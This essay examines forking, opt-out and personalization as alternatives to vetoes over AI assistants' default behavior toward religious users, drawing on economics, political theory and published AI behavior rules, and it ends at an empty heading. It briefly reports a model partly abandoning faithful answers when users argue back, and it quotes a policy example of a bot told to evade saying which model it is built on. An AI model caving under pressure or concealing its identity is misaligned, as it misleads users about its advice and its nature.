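# Forking, opt-out and personalization as substitutes for vetoes over shared AI defaults

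## What does it mean to leave a shared AI default instead of blocking it?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers its many users in much the same way unless they ask for something different. This default behavior comes partly from the developer's design and partly from accidents of training, and users disagree about what it should be. A group that objects to a default can seek the power to block it for everyone, or it can try to avoid it through a setting, an exemption for its members, another company's product or a separate version of the model. Economists and political theorists have long compared these two responses in firms, parties and states. The comparison applies to AI only under certain conditions.

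Suppose a congregation teaches that sex belongs only within marriage, and its members ask a general-purpose assistant their questions about sex. They will probably get answers close to what a secular counselor would tell them. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. When the user did not name a religion, the models answered from what the paper calls a "secular therapeutic default." They treated the user's own choice as the highest good, guilt as a symptom to relieve, and vows as open to renegotiation. The paper counts chastity among the points where this default conflicts with religious teaching, though its fullest examples concern other subjects. In one, a new employee whose weekly client meeting clashes with the Muslim Friday prayer has decided to pray alone at his desk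 and wants help arranging it. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that the congregational prayer is an obligation, then told him that only he could decide whether to put it off. A secular counselor might call that good practice, but the employee's imam probably would not.

Many Americans seem to expect AI models to mention religion more often than they do. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) compared what people expect in answers to everyday ethical questions with what models write. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the 1,125 adults surveyed expected religion to come up in 45 to 59 percent of answers, depending on the topic, while the models mentioned it in 5 to 16 percent. The work comes from a consortium of Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all universities with religious roots,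 so the researchers have a stake in the dispute. Still, the gap is large enough to be credible despite a fair amount of doubt about the choice of questions. Axios also noted the opposite worry, that more religion can feel like proselytizing, so no single default will satisfy both groups.

The congregation can demand a veto to stop the developer from shipping answers on sexual ethics that it rejects, or it can use its own version of the assistant. ChurchLeaders' *Meet the Christian Creators Designing Chatbots ‘With a Biblical Worldview’* describes a Christian-built chatbot that, on same-sex marriage, recommended "love, compassion, and respect" and added that the Bible places sexual relations only within heterosexual marriage. Members who use such a chatbot get their church's teaching without changing the assistant for everyone else.

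### Defaults, hard rules and why a default is everyone's business

A default is what an AI system does when nobody has told it to do otherwise. A user who mentions that she is a practising Catholic and gets different advice as a result has changed a default. A hard rule is one that neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch off, such as a refusal to provide a nerve agent recipe, however long and plausible the user's reason for wanting it. OpenAI drew roughly this distinction in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It promised users more power to customize ChatGPT within limits defined by society, and said that some bounds would always remain. It also wrote that many decisions about both defaults and hard bounds "should be made collectively". Companies have since built more elaborate hierarchies of rules.

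The case for deciding hard rules collectively is simple, because nobody can escape them. Defaults need more of an argument, because in principle anyone can change one. One reason to decide them collectively is the number of people they affect. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put the number of weekly users at 700 million in 2025. Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, about 70 million queries a week concern religion, 45 percent of them Islam and 34 percent Christianity. A small change in how the model talks about marriage or obligation therefore reaches more believers in a week than any preacher does. Another reason is that a user who never mentions a religion gets the default without choosing it, perhaps without knowing there was a choice.

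A shared default cannot be neutral between people who disagree. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argued that weighing one group's values against another's in the design of an AI system is a political act, since the people affected have different interests and unequal power. More data about people's preferences will not settle how to weigh them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants ChatGPT to reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", but scholars and believers reply that traditions contradict one another (ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026).

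Contradictions also occur within traditions. Kadous and colleagues wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and answered each from the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The answers differed in substance on 16 percent of the questions, mainly over matters such as the use of force, oaths and money. An earlier attempt to serve six Protestant families with a single guide failed. Even with the guide, answers scored +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 on Methodist ones, on a scale from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from it would endorse). So a "Christian version" of an assistant has a default of its own, and some Christians will dislike it. One of the developers in the ChurchLeaders story apparently anticipated this and wants his chatbot, BibleMate, to stay politically neutral on social issues that divide Christians.

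### Why minorities ask for a veto

A veto is the power of one group to block a rule, or a change to a rule, that others support. Religious groups currently have much less power than this over AI developers, which may consult them but still make the decisions. According to ABC News, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Participants at one such meeting gave feedback and discussed moral questions with the company.

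A minority has good reason to want more than a chance to be heard. It loses a majority vote, and its view barely changes a weighted average. If it loses on every question that matters to it, the promise that everyone wins sometimes is little help. A veto protects the minority without requiring it to persuade anyone.

That protection has drawbacks, because each additional veto holder is another party whose consent everyone must wait for, and who can withhold it to extract an unrelated concession. Two groups with opposite demands can also deadlock. Since an assistant has to answer somehow, deadlock leaves the existing default in place, whoever chose it. Dobbe and colleagues raised a related doubt about refusal, the outright rejection of a design. They counted it as feedback that designers need, but left open whether refusal without other feedback could ever lead to a fairer arrangement.

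### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard vocabulary for leaving instead of blocking. It considers how people respond when a firm's product gets worse, or when a party or state serves its members less well than it used to. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Voice means trying to change the organization from within, by complaint, protest or vote. Hirschman had watched the Nigerian railways fail to improve, and he wanted to know which response would prompt managers to repair the damage and how exit and voice affect each other. He generally treated exit as easy for the person leaving. Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, but managers learn from it what is wrong, whereas from exit they learn only that people have left.

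Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit. A loyal member puts up with decline for a while, and so has a motive to use voice and can still threaten to leave. Critics considered loyalty the weakest part of Hirschman's theory. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman invoked it wherever the rest of the theory failed to explain what people did. Barry also objected to the idea that people must choose between leaving and speaking up.

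The AI case supports Barry on that last point. Gloo is a technology company in Boulder, Colorado, that serves Christian organizations. Gloo (2025) described how it clones openly available models from Meta and Mistral and retrains them on data that fit its users' values. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) reported that the company also publicly grades mainstream models in seven categories, including character, finances and faith, once from a general religious standpoint and once from a Christian one. Gloo thus combines exit, by cloning models, with voice, by publishing a scorecard that developers will read.

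The AI case fits Hirschman's account badly in two respects. First, customers of a failing firm mostly agree that its product has got worse, but an answer on sexual ethics that one congregation sees as decline may look like progress to other users. A developer that loses the congregation may therefore reasonably conclude that nothing needs repair. Second, users can leave a default without leaving the company. Someone who changes a setting keeps paying for the subscription, so the developer loses no revenue and may never learn why the user wanted the change.

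### Four ways out

"Leaving" covers several quite different acts, and they differ most in who controls what happens next.

| Way out | Who acts | What changes | Who controls later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal setting | One user | The answers that user gets | The original developer |
| Group opt-out | An organization, on behalf of its members | One or more defaults, for members only | The original developer |
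| Switch of provider | A user or a group | The whole assistant | The new provider |
| Fork | A group with a copy of the model and the skill to alter it | The model itself | The makers of the fork |

A personal setting can be as small as one sentence. Kadous and colleagues tried the line "You are talking with a practising Muslim who wants to live by their faith", and its equivalents for the other traditions. For Catholicism and Sunni Islam, the two traditions the models served worst, the average score rose from −0.03 to +0.40. A one-page guide drawn from the tradition's own sources raised it to +0.71. Two language models assigned these scores, with no human raters, and the scores measure agreement with the tradition's texts, which a secular user would not want. Still, they suggest that the models can already give the counsel that believers miss, but don't detect when a believer is asking.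 The one-line setting was also fragile. In about one in six conversations that began with a faithful answer, the model partly backed down when the user argued back.

In a group opt-out, an organization obtains an exemption from a default for all its members, who otherwise keep using the shared system. A religious school might arrange for a developer to set up its pupils' accounts with the tradition's guide already in place, so that no pupil has to know about the setting or write an instruction. This reaches every pupil, but the developer has to agree to the arrangement and keep honoring it.

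Switching providers makes sense only if the providers differ, and they do. When no religion was mentioned, average scores across the eight traditions in *FaithfulBench* ranged from +0.51 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to −0.42 for Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model. In Gloo's December 2025 round, OpenAI's models ranked first from the general religious standpoint and Claude ranked first from the Christian one, though Axios reported that every model struggled with some of the faith-related measures. A user who switches also has to accept everything else about the new provider's product, including what has nothing to do with religion, and the provider can change its defaults a month later.

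A fork is a copy of a model or project that people change and control themselves. For AI this usually requires an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. In a companion experiment to *FaithfulBench*, researchers retrained Gemma, Google's open-weight model, on faithful answers. When users gave no hint of their religion, the retrained model brought religion in meaningfully on 30 percent of test questions, up from 1 percent before retraining. The change also lasted better than a guide placed in the conversation, which weakened as more text came between it and the question. The retrained model started higher and declined about half as fast.

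Of the four options, only a fork gives people a model that the original developer cannot later change. A user with a setting or a school with an exemption still gets whatever the developer ships, and someone who switches comes under another developer's control. The makers of a fork keep their version until they decide to change it, but they get the original developer's later improvements only if they copy and retrain the model again. The members of the congregation may also have no more say over the nearer authority that now controls their model than they had over the distant company.

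### What the substitution depends on

A group that can easily leave a default has less reason to stop other people from keeping it. This argument for exit as a substitute for a veto rests on four premises.

1. Real alternatives exist. A group needs a setting that changes the disputed behavior, a provider that behaves differently, or a model that it may copy and can afford to run.

2. Leaving is cheap and people know about it. The employee with the Friday meeting could have had different advice by adding one sentence about his faith, but only if he knew that the sentence mattered.

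3. The way out stays open. A developer that offers a setting can withdraw it, and a company that publishes one model's parameters need not publish the next.

4. The effects of the choice fall on those who make it. One of the *FaithfulBench* dilemmas comes from a Catholic who holds the medical proxy for a father dying of pancreatic cancer, in a place where the law permits medical assistance in dying. Both siblings favor it, and the family expects an answer by Friday. An assistant that follows Church teaching will advise against it, as this user may well want. The father and the siblings chose no setting at all, and he is the one who will live or die by the decision.

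## Why would a way out make a veto less necessary?

A veto is worth as much to a group as the group would lose if the change went ahead. Suppose the developer of a general-purpose assistant plans to make its advice on marriage more secular, and a Christian congregation could block the change. If the members would otherwise have to live with the new advice, the veto is worth a lot to them. But if they could switch to a Christian-built chatbot in an afternoon, they would lose at most that afternoon. A group that can leave never has to lose more than it would by leaving, so when leaving is easy, a veto protects the group from very little, and a developer who refuses to grant one does the group little harm.

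A simple model shows how far the argument weakens when leaving is expensive, or when the new default still affects people who have left.

### A model of what a veto is worth

Put the assistant's advice on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0 it treats the user's own choice as the last word, and at 10 it gives the last word to the user's tradition. A group wants the advice to sit at x, and the default sits at d. The group's loss is

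L(d) = min((x − d)², c) + s(x − d)²

The first term is what the group loses through its own members' use of the assistant. Because the mismatch is squared, the loss grows faster than the mismatch does. A mismatch of two points produces a loss of 4, and a mismatch of four points produces a loss of 16. The group can accept this loss or leave and lose c instead, and it chooses the smaller loss. The second term is the share s of the mismatch that reaches the group even after it leaves, because other people still use the default. A veto over a change is worth the group's loss under the new default minus its loss under the old one.

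If the congregation sits at 9 and the developer moves the default from 5 to 3, its squared mismatch rises from 16 to 36. The last column of the table adds a group of the same size at 2, which wants the change and can leave on the same terms.

| Cost of leaving (c) | Spillover (s) | Congregation's loss at 5 | Its loss at 3 | Worth of its veto | Supporters' gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
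| No exit | 0 | 16 | 36 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 16 | 30 | 14 | 8 |

With no exit, the congregation stands to lose 20 and the supporters to gain 8, so a veto looks like reasonable protection. With an exit that costs 4, the congregation loses 4 with or without a veto, because it had already left when the default was at 5. A veto would now leave the supporters 3 worse off without protecting anyone. This assumes that c is a running cost, such as the upkeep of a separate version, not a one-time fee.

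A congregation that had been happy with the old default would still benefit from a veto. If its preferred position is 5 and the default moves to 1, it loses 16 if it can't leave and 4 if it can, so its veto is still worth 4. An easy exit makes a veto worthless only to groups that have already left. For other groups, it limits the veto's value to what they would lose by leaving.

When a quarter of the mismatch reaches the congregation through other people's use of the default, that quarter accounts for the veto's entire value of 5, so making exit free would not reduce it. The supporters' stake is also 5, so the figures favor neither side.

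An exit does little good if the congregation loses 30 points by leaving. It tolerates the default at 5, leaves when the default moves to 3, and ends up 14 points worse off. Without spillover, its veto is worth nothing if leaving loses it 16 points or less. Above 16, the veto's value rises by one point for each extra point lost, up to 20, where leaving is as bad as staying. A developer who points to an exit with a loss of 30 has answered less than a third of the case for a veto, because that exit only lowers the veto's value from 20 to 14.

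The formula's main weakness is that it keeps s fixed. If other groups leave too, fewer people use the default and less of its effect should reach the congregation, though the versions those groups adopt may have effects of their own. The formula also treats a congregation as a single person, even though leaving may be easy for a programmer and close to impossible for her grandfather. Finally, it counts only protection and omits any concessions a veto holder could extract.

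### Choosing a town instead of voting in it

The economist Charles Tiebout argued that moving away can partly replace voting. Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could determine how much to supply of public goods, such as national defense, which people consume in common. They reasoned that a rational voter will understate what he wants and hope to enjoy it while others pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) replied that this need not hold for local government. A family moving to the suburbs compares schools, beaches, police and taxes, and picks the town that suits it best. By moving or staying put, it reveals what it wants, and it has no need to block what another town does.

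His result assumes that residents can move freely, know how the towns differ and have many to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't need to live near a job. Nothing one town does affects another. Each town has an ideal size, and towns below it recruit residents while towns above it lose them. He also took each town's taxes and services as fixed, so a family doesn't risk having them change after it moves, whereas AI developers don't promise to keep their defaults fixed.

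Tiebout recognized that moving is costly and described "mobility as a cost of registering demand". In his example, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, and taxes go up in every town with a beach. Residents who don't care for the beach must then decide whether the tax savings would be worth the cost of moving. The first term of the loss formula represents this choice. Tiebout also recognized that a town's actions can affect its neighbors. A town benefits if its neighbor sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if its neighbor polices badly. He accepted that towns might need some form of integration where such effects are large enough, and cited the state police and the FBI as examples.

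Tiebout noted that if there could be any number of communities, each person might end up as "his own municipal government". He set this case aside as trite, but it fits AI better than it fits towns. A user who writes her own standing instructions to an assistant is already close to that, and her neighbors don't have to move.

Later economists found that free movement does less than Tiebout hoped. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed models in which residents can move freely and vote by majority on local services. Towns in these models can still end up the wrong size, with residents who want different things. To get the efficient result, theorists had to add competing developers who design whole communities and charge for entry, which the reviewers consider generally unrealistic. This assumption may be more realistic for AI, where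 companies such as Gloo already build assistants for a chosen audience and look for customers.

The evidence from real towns is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues discuss one study that found that people move into areas where toxic pollution has fallen, and another that found that incomes vary less within school districts when a metropolitan area has more districts to choose from. But a third found that communities have grown more alike over time, although sorting should have made them more different. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) sensibly examines when household mobility is strong enough to matter, rather than whether Tiebout's theorem "holds", since nobody will ever fully meet its conditions.

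Probably not everyone needs to know the alternatives. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which used a survey of more than 500 households, argues that markets need only some informed customers, because suppliers compete for those who shop around and everybody benefits. This works well for quality or price, where informed and uninformed customers want the same thing. But they may want different things on sexual ethics, and if the users who shop around are mostly secular, competition for them will move the default further from the congregation's views.

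### When a uniform rule beats local choice

Tiebout treated effects on other jurisdictions as a complication, but Wallace Oates used them to judge whether responsibility should be local. His *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) set out the decentralization theorem. As Koethenbuerger states it in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), responsibility should be local when centralizing saves no money and no effects cross the borders between jurisdictions. When effects do cross borders, there is a trade-off. Local governments fit their services to local tastes but ignore their effects on neighbors, while a central government considers those effects but provides the same services everywhere.

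Koethenbuerger modeled two regions with different tastes, each of which benefits from a fraction of what the other spends on public goods. Local choice is better when that fraction is small, and central choice is better when it is large. In some cases a little more spillover increases the advantage of local choice, because local governments were already spending more in total and each region now gets a larger share of the other's spending. This happens only where local choice was already better, so it never changes which is better. Agrawal and colleagues report the same broad pattern from other models, along with a few special cases in which local governments deal with spillovers without central help. In one, communities make voluntary payments to each other.

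Oates gives a reason why a good exit from an AI default may not be enough. The loss model covers only the effects of a change on one group, whereas his comparison also includes the effects of that group's own choice on everyone else. A fork that suits its makers perfectly can still be a bad outcome if enough of its effects fall on others. Whether particular rules have such effects is a factual question.

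Oates's other assumption, that a central government supplies the same service everywhere, fits AI badly. He assumed this partly because local governments know local preferences better. *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, by Wallis and Oates, likewise argues for decentralizing because smaller, more homogeneous groups can have services fitted to them. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users can vary an assistant's answers from one person to the next without giving up control of it. This is enough for someone who only wants different answers, but a group that distrusts the developer will still want a model of its own.

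### Communities that people may leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) based a theory of the good society on the freedom to leave. He asked readers to imagine a world to live in, where every inhabitant could also imagine a different world and leave for it. A world is stable if nobody in it can think of another lasting world they would rather join. A world run by a tyrant isn't stable, because the subjects would all leave and form the same world without the tyrant. Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent was a framework in which people found, join and leave communities of many kinds, and nobody may force a vision of the good life on others. The communities may be as strict as they like. A kibbutz may insist on equal sharing and refuse a member who wants to stay but keep his wages, while a nation should let people opt out.

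By this reasoning, a general assistant used by strangers looks more like the nation, and a church's own fork looks more like the kibbutz. A church could legitimately give its members a chatbot with no setting for secular advice, as long as they can use a different one.

Nozick listed the ways in which the real world falls short of the imagined one. People can't conjure up the companions they want, and communities interfere with one another. Finding out about other communities takes effort or money, as does moving to them, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The philosopher Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that people may stay in a community because leaving is too hard, so their staying does not show that they like it there. The congregation facing an exit cost of 30, for example, puts up with the default at 5 and loses 16, but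 a developer who looked only at departures would count it as satisfied.

Nozick also noticed that while it is fair enough to tell people not to join a community they dislike, it is much harsher to tell them to leave one that has just changed after they have lived in it for years. He considered making the community compensate members who object to the change, so they could use the money to leave. He decided that no law was needed, since people could write such terms into the agreement when they join.

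In the loss model, a congregation that would have to pay 30 to leave needs compensation of 14, which the supporters could not cover because they gain only 8 from the change. If leaving cost 20, compensation of 4 would be enough, and the change could go ahead with nobody worse off. A developer could provide similar compensation in kind by paying for the move or by keeping the old version running for those who want it. Few users can negotiate this when they sign up for a chatbot.

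### Who has to act

In *Hard Forks, Soft Forks, Defaults and Coercion* (2017), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compared how two kinds of rule change affect people who object to them. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that follow the same rules, and its users regularly fight over changes to those rules. A soft fork adds rules, so some entries that used to be valid no longer are. A hard fork removes rules, so some invalid entries become valid. After a soft fork with majority backing, the old software still accepts the new entries, so objectors go along with the change unless they organize a split. After a hard fork, the old software rejects the new entries, so people who do nothing stay with the old rules. Buterin concluded that soft forks lean toward coercion and hard forks toward secession, and he preferred secession.

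Others in the field valued the feature he objected to. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, in *Soft forks are safer than hard forks*, called soft forks one of the best tools for upgrading Bitcoin and said its developers had used them successfully many times. A change that brings everyone along keeps the network from splitting, which is very important for a currency.

Buterin shows that how hard it is to leave depends partly on who has to act. When a company updates the model behind its assistant, every user gets the new one, and those who object have to find a way back, as after a soft fork. If it instead publishes a new open-weight model, copies of the old one keep running until their owners replace them, as after a hard fork. The comparison overstates the difficulty for AI dissenters, because a currency is nearly useless if only a handful of people accept it, while advice about marriage is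 no worse if few others get the same advice.

### Caring what other people's assistants say

Having its own chatbot may not satisfy the congregation. Its members may believe that the secular default misleads millions of people about marriage, and that this is bad for those people whether or not it affects the congregation. Changing the settings on the congregation's own chatbot does not address that concern. In the model, the concern is part of s, and if s is large enough, the veto keeps most of its value however easy it is to exit.

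Economists have studied a milder form of this concern. *Tobin Meets Oates* examines people who care how much of particular goods others receive, an attitude the paper calls solidarity. For a relevant range of such preferences, the best of the systems it compares is one in which the central government guarantees everyone a minimum and local governments may add to it from their own resources. The equivalent for an assistant would be a few hard rules for everyone, with freedom to choose beyond them. However, this system assumes people agree on what counts as an improvement. Nearly everyone wants more of a good public service, but users disagree about whether more religion improves an answer, so there is no minimum that all of them could add to.

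Nozick would have given this kind of concern no weight. He called people who would force everyone into one pattern of life "imperialistic" utopians, and expected them to oppose his framework as long as anyone disagreed with them. Knowing that people elsewhere live differently may make someone very unhappy, but in his view it does not harm her or violate her rights. He was less sure about small communities, where people can't avoid seeing what offends them, and he left open what a majority may ban from public streets.

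Nozick's position is too strict if it covers every effect on outsiders. The dying father in the assisted-dying dilemma, for example, has more at stake than a feeling about how others live. But Nozick seems right about disapproval alone, and the table suggests why. The supporters of the change can disapprove of the congregation's preferred advice as strongly as the congregation disapproves of theirs. If disapproval is enough for a veto, both sides get one, and each will block the advice the other prefers.

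### The threat to leave as a hidden veto

If a group's departure would hurt the others, its threat to leave may block a change as effectively as a vote. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) builds this into Hirschman's scheme. In the model, exit causes losses that leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Members who have invested effort in gaining a say in that policy get a share of the benefit from avoiding those losses. Similarly, in Anesi and De Donder's model in *Voting under the Threat of Secession* (2011), a country's majority may vote for a government biased toward the minority to stop the minority from seceding.

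The possibility that people will leave can influence a decision even if no one threatens to. Agrawal and colleagues describe how local governments keep taxes on capital low for fear that it will go elsewhere, and typically supply too few public goods as a result. The owners of the capital can have this effect without voting or complaining.

In the loss model, the congregation's threat to leave is credible only when its loss from leaving falls in a middle range. If that loss is below 16, the congregation has already left and cannot threaten to leave. If it is above 36, the congregation will stay even if the default moves to 3, and the developer can ignore it. In between, the congregation stays if the default remains at 5 and leaves if it moves to 3, so the developer has to weigh what it would gain from the change against what it would lose from the departure. Two groups with the same objection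 and the same loss from leaving can get opposite results if one is a school system with a large contract and the other is a parish of eighty people on free accounts. A personal setting gives neither group leverage, because the developer keeps the customer.

Legal scholars have long worried about such threats. Chen and Ordeshook (1994) quote Cass Sunstein's warning that a constitutional right to secede would create "dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation" and reduce the prospects for compromise. They add that it is therefore unsurprising that others defend veto clauses, or extra seats in the legislature, as ways to reassure regions that might otherwise refuse to join. Those writers offer a veto in place of an exit, which reverses the substitution this section describes.

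A threat to leave can also hurt the group that makes it. *Political Bargaining in a Federation* accepts that free secession may protect a minority region, but argues that regions may distort their own political choices to improve their bargaining position, and that the outcome could be wasteful and unattractive even to the minority. Leventoglu and colleagues challenge the prevailing view that constitutions are better without secession clauses, so the question is not settled even for states.

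For AI defaults, Sunstein's worry applies mainly to large customers. A congregation that pays for a few subscriptions can't blackmail a company with hundreds of millions of users, and has no reason to try if it can leave easily. A government or large business customer can blackmail the company, and may get a default changed for everyone without any other user learning that it asked.

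## What can users, groups and forkers change in current AI systems?

A parish of eighty people on free accounts can't bargain with OpenAI, so its members depend on what the company lets everyone change. In 2023, after users complained of political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to allow customization within limits defined by society. It accepted that this would include answers it strongly disagreed with. Part of its reasoning was that setting every limit alone, or building one system for everyone, would break its charter's promise to avoid undue concentration of power. But it also worried that extreme customization would produce sycophantic assistants that amplify people's existing beliefs.

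OpenAI sets those limits in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the result. Outsiders have no vote but can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes.

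### OpenAI's levels of authority

Every rule in the Model Spec and every instruction a model receives has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level. OpenAI (2025) gives full definitions of the levels in the October 2025 version. The company has since revised the document, and reorganized it on October 29, 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

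| Level | What can override it | Example from the October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing | The model refuses to write a pamphlet recruiting for ISIS |
| System | OpenAI only | The model does not write erotica, outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| Developer | Root and system rules | A tutoring company tells the model to give pupils hints instead of answers |
| User | An explicit instruction from a user or a business | The model takes an objective point of view |
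| Guideline | An explicit instruction or a mere cue | The model does not swear |

OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business or programmer who builds a product on its models, such as a company that sells a chatbot to churches. The root and system levels together contain the hard rules. OpenAI keeps the system level separate so it can vary some rules by product or by the user's age.

OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude, arguing that a business that restricts its users too much will be less competitive in an open market and that users can always go to ChatGPT instead. This argument is reasonable for a shopper annoyed by a store's chatbot, but less convincing for a pupil whose school chose the product.

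### What a cue can change

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules in the new rulebook remain defaults. How a user can override a default depends on its level. An implied request is enough to override a guideline. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it can swear even though the user didn't mention swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override them. OpenAI wants any shift in the model's factual stance to be visible to the person who asked for it.

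The 2026 revision kept this distinction. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules, and style should now follow each user's preferences. A user who wants answers from a particular perspective still has to ask for them, and the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

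The revision also added rules on memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not turn a one-time request in one context into a standing preference unless the user says so. Anything it has inferred about a user ranks below explicit instructions at the same level or above. So a Catholic who asks once for the Church's view should get it only that time, unless she says she wants it from then on.

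These rules are relevant to the employee whose weekly meeting clashes with the Friday prayer. He mentioned the prayer but did not ask for an Islamic perspective. Another company's model told him the choice was his alone, which is roughly the answer OpenAI recommends. In one of the 2025 examples, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and the approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". What *FaithfulBench* called a secular therapeutic default is therefore partly written policy at OpenAI. The company now organizes the whole Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency.

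OpenAI has a fair case for making him ask for religious counsel. A model that treated every mention of prayer as such a request would give religious advice to people who have left the faith or only want help with their calendar. But this default puts believers who don't know they need to ask at a disadvantage.

### One question at every level

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" With no other instructions, the model should either decline to give an opinion or set out the main arguments on both sides. If the model's memory includes the fact that the user is a conservative, it may choose different illustrations, but it should not take a side on that basis. If the user asks for the case against affirmative action, the model should write one. OpenAI wants its models to argue from almost any viewpoint, and its examples include an argument that Stalin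 was a good leader.

A business can change the model's default answer before a user starts a conversation. In OpenAI's example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model then answers the same question with "No" and a reason. The user may never learn that anyone changed the default. OpenAI generally permits this, though some kinds of deliberate deception would break its usage policies. OpenAI could also insert a higher-ranking message of its own, but it has promised never to use such messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

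No one's instructions should get the model to argue the point by demeaning a race, because the rule against hateful content is at root level. The rule also covers some discriminatory requests, so the model should write a roommate advertisement that excludes parents but refuse to write one that excludes white people. Because the rule lists religion too, the model may refuse to write an advertisement for a parish house that wants only Catholic lodgers.

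OpenAI has also committed to never letting customization or personalization in ChatGPT override anything above the guideline level. Read literally, this would prevent a Catholic from setting ChatGPT to answer moral questions as a Catholic, because objectivity is a user-level default, which ranks above a guideline. But elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI lets users fit the model to their preferred viewpoints and warns only against bias that third parties introduce. The commitment therefore probably restrains OpenAI and outside businesses more than it restrains users.

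The exception matters more for groups. OpenAI encourages administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to keep the same commitment, but does not require it. A religious school with such a subscription could therefore set a default based on its own tradition for all its pupils. In practice, this would be a group opt-out that lasted as long as OpenAI left administrators this discretion.

OpenAI can also move a rule from one level to another. In the 2026 revision, it lowered its rule on controlling side effects, such as deleted files or unwanted emails, from root to user level, so users can now explicitly waive what had been a hard rule. No group had the power to block the change. Mowshowitz regretted it, although he consulted an AI model whose answer was that it made no practical difference.

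A user can also follow the written rules for changing a default and still get the default answer. OpenAI treats the Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its models. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach something unintended, and no training covers every situation.

### What Anthropic leaves open

Anthropic relies less on levels and more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users. Anthropic sets the outer bounds. Operators adjust Claude within them, and users adjust it within what the operator allows.

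Operators can give Claude another name and personality, limit it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions. They can also restrict users' permissions or expand them up to the operator's own level. Users themselves can ask for crude language or harsh criticism, and can tell Claude to stop recommending professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided nothing suggests they are at risk. Claude should be more cautious about requests to loosen a default than about requests to be more careful.

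Operators can't remove some protections for users. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The first protection matters most for users' ability to switch products, since people who don't know that a product's help has been restricted have no reason to try another.

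Neither operators nor users can switch off Anthropic's fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints. Fortune (2026) reported that one forbids meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. Others forbid sexual material involving children and help for anyone trying to seize extreme and illegitimate power. For most other behavior, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons so that Claude can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. It acknowledges that firm rules are more predictable and easier to test, but thinks they produce bad results when a model follows them too rigidly.

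OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules on contested political questions. Like OpenAI's models, Claude should give balanced information and not share its opinions by default, and an operator can generally change that. Their rules on honesty differ more. In a 2025 OpenAI example, a business wants to hide that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." An operator can have Claude decline to say which model it is, but Claude should not deny being Claude. Honesty is not one of Anthropic's hard constraints, though Askell and colleagues describe it as close to one.

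OpenAI's design is easier to plan around because a group can look up a rule, find its level and know who is allowed to change it. With Claude, a group is less able to predict whether an unusual request will succeed. But Claude's use of judgment may help people who never make a request. In *FaithfulBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the most faithful answers of the five models when users did not name a religion. Perhaps it picked up cues that a stricter rule would have required it to ignore, although the test can't separate this from other differences in training.

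### Asking the public about defaults

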